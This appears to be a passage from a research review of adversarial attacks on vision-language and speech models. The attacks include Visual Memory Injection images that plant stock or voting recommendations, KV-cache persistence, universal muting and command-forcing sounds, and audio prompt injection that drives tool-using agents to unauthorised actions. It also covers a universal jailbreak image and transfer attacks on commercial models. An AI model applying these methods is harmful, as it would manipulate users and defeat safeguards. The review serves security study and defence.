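Perturbed pictures can fool commercial models, despite the failure on GPT-4o. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) trained perturbations on several public CLIP models to make one picture look like another to a VLM. In tests of false identification and of evading filters for sexual content, 22% to 100% of these attacks worked across six commercial models. The attacks change what the model recognizes in the picture, so the attacker doesn't need to change how it answers. Zhang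 and colleagues attribute the better transfer to visual features that different models share.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each self-interpreting perturbation on a single photograph, with answers about that photograph, and did not test whether it works on a different picture. Lan and colleagues write that a perturbation trained this way can't be applied to other images. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the procedure, which took one to three and a half hours depending on the model, for every picture.

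## An image that acts only when a chosen topic comes up

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained images that don't affect a model's answers until the user asks for one particular kind of advice. This gives the user fewer chances to notice the attack than an image that slants every answer. In their main example, someone finds a photograph of a landmark online, asks a VLM where the landmark is and gets the right answer. After many questions about other things, the user asks which stock to buy, and the model recommends GameStop.

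The perturbation has to work on the chosen topic in conversations and wordings that the attacker never trained on, yet have no visible effect on any other question. These requirements conflict, because methods that make a perturbation work more widely can also make it affect unrelated questions. CroPA's images, for example, also changed answers to questions outside the subject they were trained on.

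### Why a picture from the first turn still matters

Before each reply, a chatbot processes the conversation again, including the visual vectors of any picture the user supplied at the start. The model can use those vectors in generating every new token through attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. Schlarmann and Hein describe the picture as a persistent "visual memory" and call the attack Visual Memory Injection.

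The images used by Bagdasaryan and colleagues influenced later answers through a rule the model wrote in its first reply, where the user could read it. Visual Memory Injection leaves no such text in the conversation, so the image has to influence the answer directly when the trigger question comes up.

A later experiment confirms that the original method works only if the model can still attend to the picture when the trigger question arrives. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested pictures made by that method on Qwen3-VL. When they blocked the model's attention to the picture from the trigger question onward, the success rate fell to zero and the model declined to give the recommendation.

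### Two answers and seven conversations

The attacker picks two pairs of question and answer. The anchor pair, $t_a$ and $y_a$, is a harmless question for the first turn and the normal answer to it. The trigger pair, $t_\ast$ and $y_\ast$, is the question that should set off the attack and the answer the attacker wants. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(y_a \mid x+\delta,\; t_a)\;-\;\log p(y_\ast \mid x+\delta,\; c_k,\; t_\ast) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

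where $c_k$ is the conversation that comes before the trigger at turn $k$. It opens with the anchor pair and continues with $k-2$ unrelated questions and the model's ordinary answers to them. Schlarmann and Hein call the use of the anchor term benign anchoring.

They also vary $k$ during training, a method they call context-cycling. At first the trigger question directly follows the anchor. Every five steps the conversation grows by one unrelated exchange, until there are six and the trigger comes at turn eight, and then the cycle restarts. One cycle takes 35 steps, so a 2,000-step run completes about 57 cycles and spends about 285 steps on each length.

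The objective uses the unrelated answers only as input, so neither term rewards the model for answering normally between the first turn and the trigger. An image that made the model recommend GameStop in reply to everything after the first question would reach just as low a loss. So if the model stays on the subject when a user asks about Wi-Fi, the perturbation has generalised from a single example of normal behaviour.

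One likely reason is that a trigger question about stocks already makes company names plausible, so a modest boost from the image is enough to put GameStop first. The same boost after a question about Wi-Fi would leave GameStop far behind the ordinary answers. Once the loss is low, there is little left for training to gain from a stronger boost.

### Four recommendations

Schlarmann and Hein attacked three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, each with eight to nine billion weights. They used 20 random COCO photographs and 20 photographs of striking but lesser-known landmarks, and trained a separate perturbation for each case.

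| Pictures | Anchor question | Trigger question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Where the place is | Which stock to buy | "You should buy GameStop (GME) stock immediately." |
| Landmarks | Where the place is | Which party to vote for | "You should vote for the National Freedom Party (NFP)." |
| COCO | A short caption | Which new car to buy | "I strongly recommend the Apple iCar." |
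| COCO | A short caption | Which new phone to buy | "I strongly recommend the Motorola Moto G56." |

An attack counted as a success only if it met two conditions. The reply to the trigger question had to contain the target's name, with no mention of listed rivals and no phrase such as "not buy GameStop". No earlier reply in the conversation could contain the target's name, which ruled out images that make the model advertise GameStop from the start.

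Four people checked 56 replies from conversations that the keyword criterion had counted as successes. Their judgements of whether a reply showed the target behaviour matched the keyword result every time, and they rated 95.2% of the unrelated answers helpful. The check shows that the criterion rarely counts a failure as a success, but not how many real successes it misses, because no replies came from conversations it had counted as failures.

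The keywords also don't measure subtler damage to the unrelated answers. In one printed conversation, a user asked about organising email, and Qwen2.5-VL said they couldn't do this with the picture before giving some tips. In another, a user asked for affordable European destinations, and it suggested Seville and the landmark in the photograph. Both replies pass because neither mentions GameStop.

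### Long conversations on new subjects

The longest test conversations had 27 turns: the anchor question, 25 unrelated questions and the trigger. The model wrote its own answers, so even a familiar question could lead to text that training had not included. One set of 25 questions began with the six from training, and two other sets were entirely new. The Diverse set ranged from snooker to heat pumps, while the Holiday questions all belonged to one long discussion of a trip to Greece or Thailand.

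The attack succeeded at least some of the time for every model and every target, including on the new sets of questions, and some successes came after more than 10,000 tokens of conversation. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. Success rates varied a good deal with the model, the target and the set of questions.

Some questions in the Diverse set are close to the trigger topics. The fourth asks what to consider when buying a used car, and others concern electric vehicles and ranked-choice voting. These questions are the best test of whether the perturbation can distinguish its trigger topic from similar ones. If the attack with the car target succeeds after the fourth question, the model must have discussed buying a used car without mentioning the iCar. But Schlarmann and Hein don't report leaks for these questions separately, so it is unclear whether they caused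 more failures than the rest.

Schlarmann and Hein wrote three alternative wordings for each anchor and trigger, such as "What is a good stock to bet on?", and success fell only slightly when they replaced both questions. But every alternative trigger is still a request to choose or recommend something. Together with the used-car question, this suggests that the perturbation responds to requests for a recommendation within a topic, not to the topic as a whole. Schlarmann and Hein did not test questions in between, such as whether some other company's shares are a good buy.

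### Reasons the model made up

The models often defended the forced recommendation. Qwen2.5-VL praised the safety features and engine of the Apple iCar, which does not exist. It also gave detailed specifications for the Moto G56, a phone released after the model, and most of the specifications that Schlarmann and Hein could check were wrong. In one conversation, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 wrote that it had bought GameStop shares earlier that day.

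None of this was in the training target, which ends after one sentence. A language model that has begun a recommendation tends to continue with reasons, which helps the attacker because they make the output look more like a normal answer.

The model's reasons also suggest that the picture conveys little. In one conversation Qwen3-VL said the National Freedom Party would cut regulation, and in another it described the party as progressive and in favor of equality. The perturbation seems to supply a name and an opening sentence, and the model invents the rest each time. Bailey and colleagues' Eiffel Tower picture had to convey more, because the model's answers all had to fit one false fact.

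Occasionally even the name was wrong. One image led Qwen3-VL to recommend the Apple iMac as a new car, and the model then explained that an iMac is a desktop computer.

### What each part of the training adds

Schlarmann and Hein compared the full method with three simpler versions, using Qwen3-VL and the stock target. The simplest is essentially the attack from their 2023 study of forced captions.

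| Anchor answer in the loss | Unrelated turns in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Fails almost completely after the first turn |
| Yes | None | Better, but only in very short conversations |
| Yes | A fixed eight-turn conversation | Considerably better at all lengths |
| Yes | Varying from none to six | Best, especially after several turns |

Measuring the two conditions separately on the Holiday questions shows why. The simplest version sometimes produced the GameStop recommendation at the right moment, but it often mentioned GameStop earlier too, so few conversations met both conditions. Adding the anchor greatly reduced these early mentions, but the images still failed at other conversation lengths. Context-cycling gave the highest rate of target answers at the trigger, with no more early mentions than the fixed conversation. Anchoring is therefore mostly what keeps the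 recommendation from appearing before the trigger, and the unrelated turns help the images work across conversation lengths.

When leaks occurred, they came early in the conversation. The share of conversations without a leak hardly changed as the conversations got longer, so an image that had not leaked in the first few turns usually did not leak later.

Success rose substantially between 500 and 2,000 optimisation steps, but 8,000 steps brought no consistent gain and did worse on the Holiday questions. With so little training text, the image had evidently begun to overfit those particular conversations.

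### How little unrelated text was needed

The training text consists of one anchor pair, one trigger pair and six unrelated exchanges, which always appear in the same order. They form seven conversations, each containing the one before it. This is far less text than the 52,000 instructions Bailey and colleagues used to force a constant reply.

However, an image that forces a constant reply must work whatever the user types last, so its training prompts must represent all of those possibilities. Here the last question always asks for one kind of recommendation, and the unrelated turns only separate the image from that question. Training on them has to make the perturbation work despite the intervening text, and six exchanges on budgeting apps, network protocols, Thanksgiving food, slow Wi-Fi, sleep and curling were apparently enough for that.

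The behaviour comes from the trigger pair, which specifies it exactly and contributes to the loss at every step. The unrelated turns are why it carries over to new conversations.

Longer training conversations can extend that reach. Dobre and colleagues trained pictures with up to six, 12 or 20 unrelated turns, drawing on a pool of 25 questions instead of six. Their attack was harder because the model no longer had access to the picture when the trigger question arrived. After 100 unrelated turns, the average success rate for the stock target was 23% with training on up to six turns and 42% with up to 12. Training on up to 20 brought no further improvement.

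They kept the number of steps for each conversation length constant, so the 12-turn runs took about 3,700 steps in total, against 2,000. The extra steps alone are unlikely to be the explanation, since Schlarmann and Hein saw no consistent gain from using 8,000. Picking the best of three pictures for each photograph raised the rates to 50% and 85%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the pictures were chosen using the same test conversations, but an attacker does have a similar advantage, since they can try several pictures and publish only the ones that work.

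### When the model can no longer see the picture

The pictures in those longer tests could work without being visible because of how models store a conversation. For every token, each layer computes a key, which is used to match the token with later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. Software keeps these vectors in a key–value cache to avoid recomputing them. If it later drops the picture to save memory, the cache still holds the vectors for the words that followed, which the model computed while the picture was still in its input.

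The original Visual Memory Injection pictures don't exploit this. Dobre and colleagues trained new ones that do, by computing the trigger term with the picture hidden, so the loss can fall only if the picture leaves a trace in the cached vectors of the ordinary conversation. With the original images, targets and criterion on Qwen3-VL, success was about 80% to 90% for the stock and the party and 40% to 60% for the car and the phone. The car and the phone were always paired with COCO photographs, and the stock and the party with landmarks, so either the target or the picture could explain the difference.

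To check whether the trace was in the cache or in the wording of the earlier answers, they took a conversation produced with a trained picture and recomputed its cache with the unaltered picture. The attack never worked, even though the text was identical. They also tried the reverse, combining a cache computed with the trained picture with a conversation the model had written with the unaltered one. This produced the target in 57% to 92% of the cases where the attack had originally worked, depending on when the picture disappeared during training.

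The effect also occurred on Gemma-4-12B, where most layers can attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. The target appeared in more than 90% of conversations after up to three unrelated turns, and in 73% after six.

Dobre and colleagues also measured the quality of the answers to unrelated prompts by having another language model compare each one with the model's answer when shown the unaltered picture. For the phone target, the average score was only 0.46 out of 1. They then changed the training in several ways, mainly by adding a loss that keeps the probabilities for the opening of each unrelated answer close to those of the unattacked model. The score rose to 0.92, with little change in the attack's success. Like Prompt Matching, the added loss uses soft targets, but it uses them to preserve the model's behaviour rather than change it.

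The same changes reduced success in the harder setting, where the model received the picture only while answering the first question. The success rate fell from 62% to 32% for the car and from 50% to 18% for the phone, and the ordinary answers did not consistently improve. When the picture has little opportunity to influence the model, training it to have no effect on other topics evidently weakens its effect on the chosen one.

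Some systems shorten long conversations by having the model write a summary and continue from it. If the system keeps the summary's cached vectors, the attack can survive this too. With the best of three pictures trained for this case, the trigger worked in 89% of conversations when the picture stayed visible until the summary was complete, and in 70% when the model had seen it only on the first turn. A summary that mentioned the target counted as a failure. Recomputing the cache from the remaining text removes the effect but takes extra time and memory.

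### Fine-tuned descendants and closed models

Companies often build products by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further on their own data. To test whether fine-tuning removes the weakness, Schlarmann and Hein tried stock pictures trained on Qwen3-VL on two models fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and the other for medicine. Success rates were similar to those on Qwen3-VL. An attacker may therefore be able to reach users of a private model by using the public model it was built from, though two fine-tuned models and one target are a small sample.

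Transfer to a fine-tuned model is much easier than transfer between unrelated models, since fine-tuning starts from the weights the attacker used. Schlarmann and Hein call it an open challenge to attack models available only through an API, a service that returns answers without revealing the weights. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in pictures, found that even a strengthened gradient-based attack was not effective at making such models write a chosen output.

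The delay complicates defence. Checking the first reply doesn't expose the attack, because the training made that reply normal, and a defender doesn't know which later question to try. Defences that clean the picture or use a sturdier encoder don't depend on the topic. Malik and colleagues' robust models are natural candidates because they suppressed forced captions at the same budget of 8/255, but a forced caption is a different attack. *AVERT* (2026), a defence from November, was likewise developed with other attacks in mind. Its tests cover four kinds of injection through pictures, including Bailey and colleagues' fixed strings and Zhang and colleagues' self-interpreting images, but not Visual Memory Injection.

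## A short sound that controls a speech model across recordings and tasks

Most of the VLM experiments kept one picture and varied the prompt. With speech, the recording changes every time because each user says something new, so an attacker who wants one sound to work for everyone needs it to work on recordings that haven't been made yet. Several groups have tested such sounds on speech datasets they didn't train on, but few of the VLM experiments ran the equivalent test with pictures.

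### Silencing a speech recogniser

Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, writes a transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end-of-text token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a short sound that makes Whisper produce this token first, so that the transcript is empty. They placed the sound before the speech instead of mixing the two. The objective is

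$$\max_{a}\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|a\|_\infty \le 0.02$$

where $a$ is the trained sound, $x^{(j)}$ is a training recording, $\oplus$ joins the two end to end, and $y_1$ is the first token of the transcript. Taking logarithms turns this into the standard objective, with the sum over recordings instead of prompts.

The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, which gives the attacker 10,240 numbers to adjust. Values in digital recordings usually range from −1 to 1, so the limit of 0.02 is 2% of the maximum amplitude. Raina and colleagues expect the sound to resemble static.

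They trained a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, using 2,864 recordings (about five hours) from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. They then tested it on new audiobook recordings and three other English collections: TED talks, British television, and Artie, a set of clips from speakers of varied backgrounds. They also had the models translate foreign speech into English. For the four multilingual models, the percentages of recordings with an empty output were:

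| Whisper model | Audiobooks | Talks | Television | Artie | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Base | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Small | 98.7 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 97.0 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| Medium | 97.8 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

The four English-only models gave empty transcripts for 92% to 100% of recordings in every English collection. Random sounds of the same length had no effect. The sound therefore transfers very well to new English recordings, even from audiobooks to television. The translation results are much weaker for all except the smallest model. Those tests changed both the language and the task, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

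The recordings that the sound failed to mute were mostly long. On the medium model, their normal transcripts averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the muted recordings. The sound still shortened these transcripts to 25 words on average, almost entirely by leaving words out.

Sounds made for one size of Whisper model had a 0% success rate on other sizes. Raina and colleagues suggest that different models associate ordinary words with similar sounds because they learn from real speech. The end-of-text token has no sound of its own, so the attacker has to find a different sound for each model.

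### Why silence is easier to force than a new task

To mute Whisper, an attacker only has to make it produce the token that ends the output, which is the same for every recording. Forcing it to output a chosen sentence is harder because every token has to be right.

In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) pursued a more demanding goal. They trained a sound to make the medium model translate speech into English when it was set to transcribe. For training targets, they used Whisper's own output for each recording in its translation setting. As in Prompt Matching, the model generated the targets under a different instruction, but these were hard targets and every one displayed the behaviour.

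When the sound had the same length and amplitude limit as the muting sound, a language detector gave the outputs for French speech an average 43% probability of being English. Raising the amplitude limit to 0.2 increased this to 62%. Reaching 98% required a 5.12-second sound with a limit of 2.0, which is effectively no limit. The muting sound silenced the same model on 98% of English audiobook recordings but did badly on French, so the two attacks aren't exactly comparable.

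The sound almost always either switched Whisper fully to translation or left it transcribing, and a stronger sound switched more recordings. Sounds trained separately for German, Russian and Korean also made at least 95% of the output English, but with more invented words. For Russian, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one when Whisper translated normally.

### New recordings and new instructions

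Speech language models connect a speech encoder to a general language model, so they can follow many more instructions than Whisper. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. Qwen2-Audio uses a Whisper encoder and a language model with seven billion weights.

Muting these models took longer sounds. A 0.64-second sound never muted Qwen2-Audio, but a 1.6-second sound muted it on 96% of new audiobook recordings and a 3.2-second sound on 99.9%. These sounds had no amplitude limit, but a limit of 0.02 lowered the 3.2-second sound's success rate only to 98%. A 3.2-second sound muted Granite-Speech 98.5% of the time when the model always chose the most probable next token. The rate was 46% with beam search, which compares several candidate texts and here favoured longer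 ones.

Ma and colleagues then varied the language and the instruction separately. They had trained the Qwen2-Audio sound only on English audiobooks and only with the instruction to transcribe. The percentages of muted recordings were:

| Instruction | Audiobooks | Talks | Television | Artie | French | German | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | 99.9 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 74.0 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
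| Translate into French | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 58.7 | 88.9 | 99.8 |
| Identify the speaker's gender | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 92.6 | 77.9 |

Neither change alone weakened the sound's effect much, and the sound usually still worked when both were made together. Similarity to the training speech doesn't predict the failures well, since German is much closer to English than Japanese or Chinese is.

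A second sound made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when the instruction was to translate it into French. About 96% of the output was English, and its word error rate was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% for an ordinary request to transcribe. The sound worked equally well when the instruction asked for Chinese, which had not appeared in training.

How far this effect spread depended on who wrote the training transcripts. When Qwen2-Audio wrote them, it still identified a speaker's gender correctly 91% of the time, but it usually answered in English when asked to reply in French. When people wrote them, accuracy on the gender task fell from 93% to 61% because the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering. Ma and colleagues think the human transcripts made the sound overfit to transcription. The model's own transcripts were already close to what it would write, so the sound may have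 had less to change.

### Silencing only some speakers

Some of Ma and colleagues' sounds act only on chosen speakers, much like the images that act only on a chosen topic. They trained these sounds to make the model output the end-of-text token for recordings from the chosen group and its normal transcript for everyone else. A sound aimed at women muted 92% of women's recordings, but also mistakenly muted 15% of men's. A sound aimed at men muted 71% of men's recordings and left most of the women's transcripts intact.

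The same sound precedes the speech in every recording, so the distinction between speakers must come from how the model processes the voice. When the sound was aimed at women, recordings to which Qwen2-Audio assigned a higher probability of a male speaker got longer transcripts.

Ma and colleagues also trained sounds to mute speech in one language but not in another. The last column gives the result with an amplitude limit of 0.02.

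| Language to mute | Language to spare | Muted as intended (%) | Muted by mistake (%) | Muted as intended, quiet sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 85.4 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| French | English | 62.1 | 2.6 | 32.5 |
| English | Chinese | 85.4 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| Chinese | English | 92.6 | 0.0 | 63.7 |

Limiting the amplitude barely weakened the sound that muted everyone, but it removed most of the selective effect for English. The gender-based sounds were less affected, at 85% for women and 68% for men. All the selective tests used new recordings from the collection used for training, so it's unknown whether these sounds work on other collections.

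### Forcing whole sentences

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, trained one perturbation for each target sentence and mixed it into the speech. They synthesised a recording of the sentence, ran it through Qwen2-Audio's encoder, and trained the perturbation to make any other recording produce nearly the same vectors. The attacker doesn't need the language model for this. Because both sets of vectors come from the same encoder, the modality gap that stopped Bagdasaryan and colleagues doesn't arise.

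They trained the sound on LibriSpeech with an amplitude limit of 0.02 and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's transcript matched the target sentence, apart from differences in capitals, punctuation and the spelling of "Qwen".

| Target | Telephone-style speech | New audiobooks | One-second commands |
|---|---|---|---|
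| "Hey Qwen" | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| "Unlock the door" | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| "I will delete your data" | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |

The perturbation therefore controls what speech the model recognizes in almost any recording. Ziv and colleagues did not measure whether a model would then act on the command.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations could force actions as well as replies. Their design is closer to the image experiments, because each perturbation is made for one 15-second recording and only the user's instruction changes. They disguised the perturbation as an echo and trained it with 100 spoken and written instructions, using an extra loss to increase the model's attention to the recording.

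Across 13 models, the target text appeared in an average of 89% to 95% of replies to 100 new instructions, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 23% to 57%. It converts sound into only 1,000 distinct tokens, which probably gives the attacker few ways to alter the model's input. The attack also made three models that can use tools carry out unauthorised actions, such as downloading a file, in 79% to 96% of cases on average.

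Training on more instructions made the perturbations work more often, much as it had for Luo and colleagues' "unknown" pictures. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, perturbations trained on one spoken and one written instruction produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of tests, while those trained on many succeeded in more than 77%. With only 20 training instructions, the target text appeared in at least 81% of replies.

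Some of these recordings also worked on commercial voice agents. Chen and colleagues selected 50 successful trials on open models for each kind of misbehaviour and sent the recordings to agents from Microsoft and Mistral built on the same or closely related models. Success rates ranged from 52% to 98%. They were lower, between 14% and 65%, on a larger Mistral agent with the same audio encoder but a different language model.

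### Through the air and after compression

An attacker who can't alter a recording might play a sound in the room. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played trained sounds from a laptop's speaker, recorded them on an iPhone and gave the recordings to Qwen2-Audio. The targets were sentences such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X". Nobody was speaking, so the experiment tests whether the sounds still work after being played aloud and recorded, but not whether they work alongside new speech.

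Sounds trained without allowing for the effects of travelling through the air never worked when played aloud. Sadasivan and colleagues then shifted the sound in time, added noise and removed random frequency bands during training. With all three changes, all ten sampled outputs contained the target. Seven did when training left out the added noise, and none did when it left out the removal of frequency bands. A sound for "Hey Qwen" also kept working after they changed the model's system prompt and told it to ignore background noise.

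EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound, reduced the success rate of the phone recording of "Hey Qwen" to zero at every quality setting. The original file worked only at the highest setting, and then only half the time. Changing the sampling rate by 20% also defeated the phone recording but not the original. Sadasivan and colleagues had not trained the sound to survive either change. They expect that an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt the sound to it, as they had done for shifts in time.

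### What the sounds could do that the pictures couldn't

Luo and colleagues' perturbations almost never worked when both the prompt and the picture were new. Ma and colleagues' muting sound worked on at least 85% of recordings when both the instruction and the collection of English speech were new. This difference is more likely to come from the training data than from where the perturbation is added. Ma and colleagues trained on thousands of recordings, while Luo and colleagues trained each perturbation on one picture. The muting sound does come before the speech, so the user's words don't alter it, whereas a perturbation added to a picture is mixed with the picture's own pixels. But Ziv and colleagues, who also trained on thousands of recordings, mixed their perturbations into the speech and still got strong transfer.

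The training recordings were unrelated to the forced output, and they could come from a different source than the test recordings or be in a different language. But they were all speech, and none of these studies trained a universal sound on music or plain noise, the closest equivalents of the white images and random pixels that failed with classifiers. The training data were also unrelated to the behaviour only in the weaker sense, because the targets always displayed it.

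Muting is also much simpler than most of the behaviours forced with pictures. It is most like the constant reply, and none of the audio experiments involved anything like the Eiffel Tower belief. Chen and colleagues did force false statements, but as fixed replies, and two of their models often corrected the statement later in the conversation.

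## Moving a perturbation to new pictures and new models

As with speech, an attacker may want one perturbation to work on pictures that other people choose and on models whose weights are secret. Luo and colleagues' "unknown" perturbations rarely carried over to new pictures, but later researchers tried to make ones that could be reused on any picture.

### One synthetic picture for every question

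An attacker who can choose the picture doesn't need the perturbation to work on others. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, optimized a single synthetic picture to make a safety-trained model begin every reply with "Sure, here it is". Each training step used one question drawn at random from 100 harmless and 50 harmful ones. Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers could break the attack, so they also added random noise about as large as the rounding error during training.

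A second version drew the target at random from a set of agreeable openings. The table gives the percentage of replies to SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, that the safety classifier Llama Guard classified as unsafe. For the second column, the researchers wrote "Sure, here it is" at the start of each reply instead of using a trained picture.

| Model | Request alone | Opening supplied as text | Picture, one target | Picture, several targets |
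|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1.9 | 40.1 | 20.5 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4 | 16.0 | 48.3 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5 | 45.3 | 43.2 | 87.3 |

Llama Guard was given only the reply, so a reply that agreed and then stopped would probably have counted as safe. This may be why training on one target did worse. Bailey and colleagues' safety override had a similar problem when the picture fit the opening words too closely. Varying the opening makes this overfitting harder.

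The attack works with many questions, but only with the trained picture. It is also easy to notice, because the picture doesn't look like a real photograph.

### Noise for any photograph

*AnyAttack* (2024) presents a way to hide the content of one picture in another. The image encoder CLIP turns the target picture into a list of 768 numbers that represent its content. A decoder network then turns this list into noise within the budget. The attacker adds the noise to an unrelated photograph, and a VLM should then describe the target picture instead.

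The decoder trains on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It needs no labels or chosen texts, because the target picture serves as the goal. After that, making noise for a new target takes one pass through the two networks, with no further training.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao combined the two methods. They used Rahmatullaev and colleagues' method to train synthetic pictures, each meant to make a model output one of seven short phrases, such as "visit www.example.com". They then passed each picture through the *AnyAttack* decoder and added the resulting noise, limited to 16/255, to three photographs and four screenshots or scans.

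Liu and Lao trained a synthetic picture for each phrase on sets of two, three and four open VLMs, which gave 21 synthetic pictures and 147 altered ones. Every model in a set answered 15 questions about each of that set's altered pictures and the same questions about the unaltered versions, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers to compare. The models were the ones used in training, and the questions were among the 60 used in training, so the only added difficulty was that the synthetic picture had been replaced by noise on another picture.

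### Changed answers and delivered messages

Liu and Lao measured separately whether an answer changed and whether it contained the attacker's message. A text-comparison program found a clear difference in 66.4% of pairs. A language model acting as judge found some trace of the target in 50 pairs (0.756%), and the exact text in two of them (0.030%). Another 17 had a related expression, such as "account number" when the target asked for a card number. The other 31 shared only the target's theme.

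| Model | Pairs | Changed, by program (%) | Substantially changed, by judge (%) | Any trace of target (%) | Exact text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2,205 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-VL | 735 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 1,470 | 98.6 | 63.0 | 1.57 | 0 |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

A single success rate doesn't show this gap, because the rate depends on what counts as success. For Qwen2.5-VL, it is 100% if any clear change counts, 0.9% if the answer must contain some trace of the target, and 0.09% if the answer must contain the exact text. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the model would care about the first figure, while one who wants users to visit a website would care about the last.

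Even the first figure needs caution, because the program counts rewording as a change, and noise with no target might also make a model reword its answers.

The overall figures also combine very different results, because BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the pairs and its answers never changed. Without it, 99.5% of answers changed and 1.1% contained a trace of the target. BLIP-2 also explains why training on more models appeared to help. The share of changed answers rose from 50.0% with two models to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. BLIP-2 was in every set, so the shares would be about a half, two thirds and three quarters if nearly every answer from the other models changed regardless of the set's size.

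Both exact matches came from Qwen2.5-VL, with the web address as the target. In the example Liu and Lao print, the picture was a screenshot of Python code and the prompt was a request for all its text. The model described a web browser instead and included the address. Liu and Lao conclude that screenshots and documents are easier to attack because answers about them often contain addresses and account details anyway. The clearest cases support this, but traces of the target appeared about as often in answers about screenshots and documents (0.77%) as in answers about photographs (0.74%).

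### What the decoder loses

The low delivery rates don't measure how well an attacker can force text by training a picture directly. The decoder receives only CLIP's description of the synthetic picture, and it learned to reproduce the content of pictures, not exact phrases. Liu and Lao acknowledge that the decoder loses part of the target, but they didn't test the synthetic pictures on their own, so it is unclear how much. Bailey and colleagues trained their perturbation directly on the picture that carried it, and it forced an exact sentence on 99% of new instructions with half the budget.

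Liu and Lao offer three possible reasons why BLIP-2 was unaffected. The decoder may drop whatever part of the signal works on BLIP-2, BLIP-2 shrinks the picture and compresses it into 32 vectors, and its gradients may have had little influence on the joint training. They suggest that such compression could be a defence that takes little computation. However, Luo and colleagues made BLIP-2 answer "unknown" in 86% of tests with the same budget of 16/255, so its design doesn't protect it from perturbations trained on it directly. None of the 2,205 answers changed, which is odd and could also be due to a fault in the experiment.

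### Making commercial models see another picture

Lu, Yu and colleagues (January 2026) had more success with new pictures by changing the goal. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, they trained one perturbation to make any photograph look like a chosen target picture. They couldn't access the weights of the commercial models they attacked, so they trained the perturbation on several public image encoders.

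1. Take a target picture and 20 ordinary photographs, and add the same perturbation to all the photographs.
2. Compute the encoders' features for the altered photographs and for several crops of the target picture, including one around the area that gets the most attention from the encoder.
3. Adjust the perturbation to make the two sets of features more similar, giving more weight to the parts of each photograph that already resemble part of the target.

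Training starts from a perturbation that the researchers had already trained to adapt quickly to many different targets, rather than from zero. The budget is again 16/255.

For each of 100 target pictures, Lu and colleagues tested the perturbation on 30 new photographs. The commercial model described the target picture and the altered photograph, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as success. They compared their method with *AnyAttack*, with an earlier type of universal perturbation adapted to the same task, and with FOA-Attack, which trains a perturbation for a single photograph. Each cell gives the success rate (%) on new photographs, then on the training photographs.

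| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnyAttack* | 6.1 / 6.2 | 6.4 / 6.4 | 5.3 / 5.0 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 / 93.0 | 3.1 / 85.4 | 2.6 / 18.0 |
| Earlier universal method | 38.0 / 66.7 | 36.8 / 61.3 | 8.7 / 13.8 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 61.7 / 85.5 | 56.7 / 75.5 | 15.9 / 25.0 |

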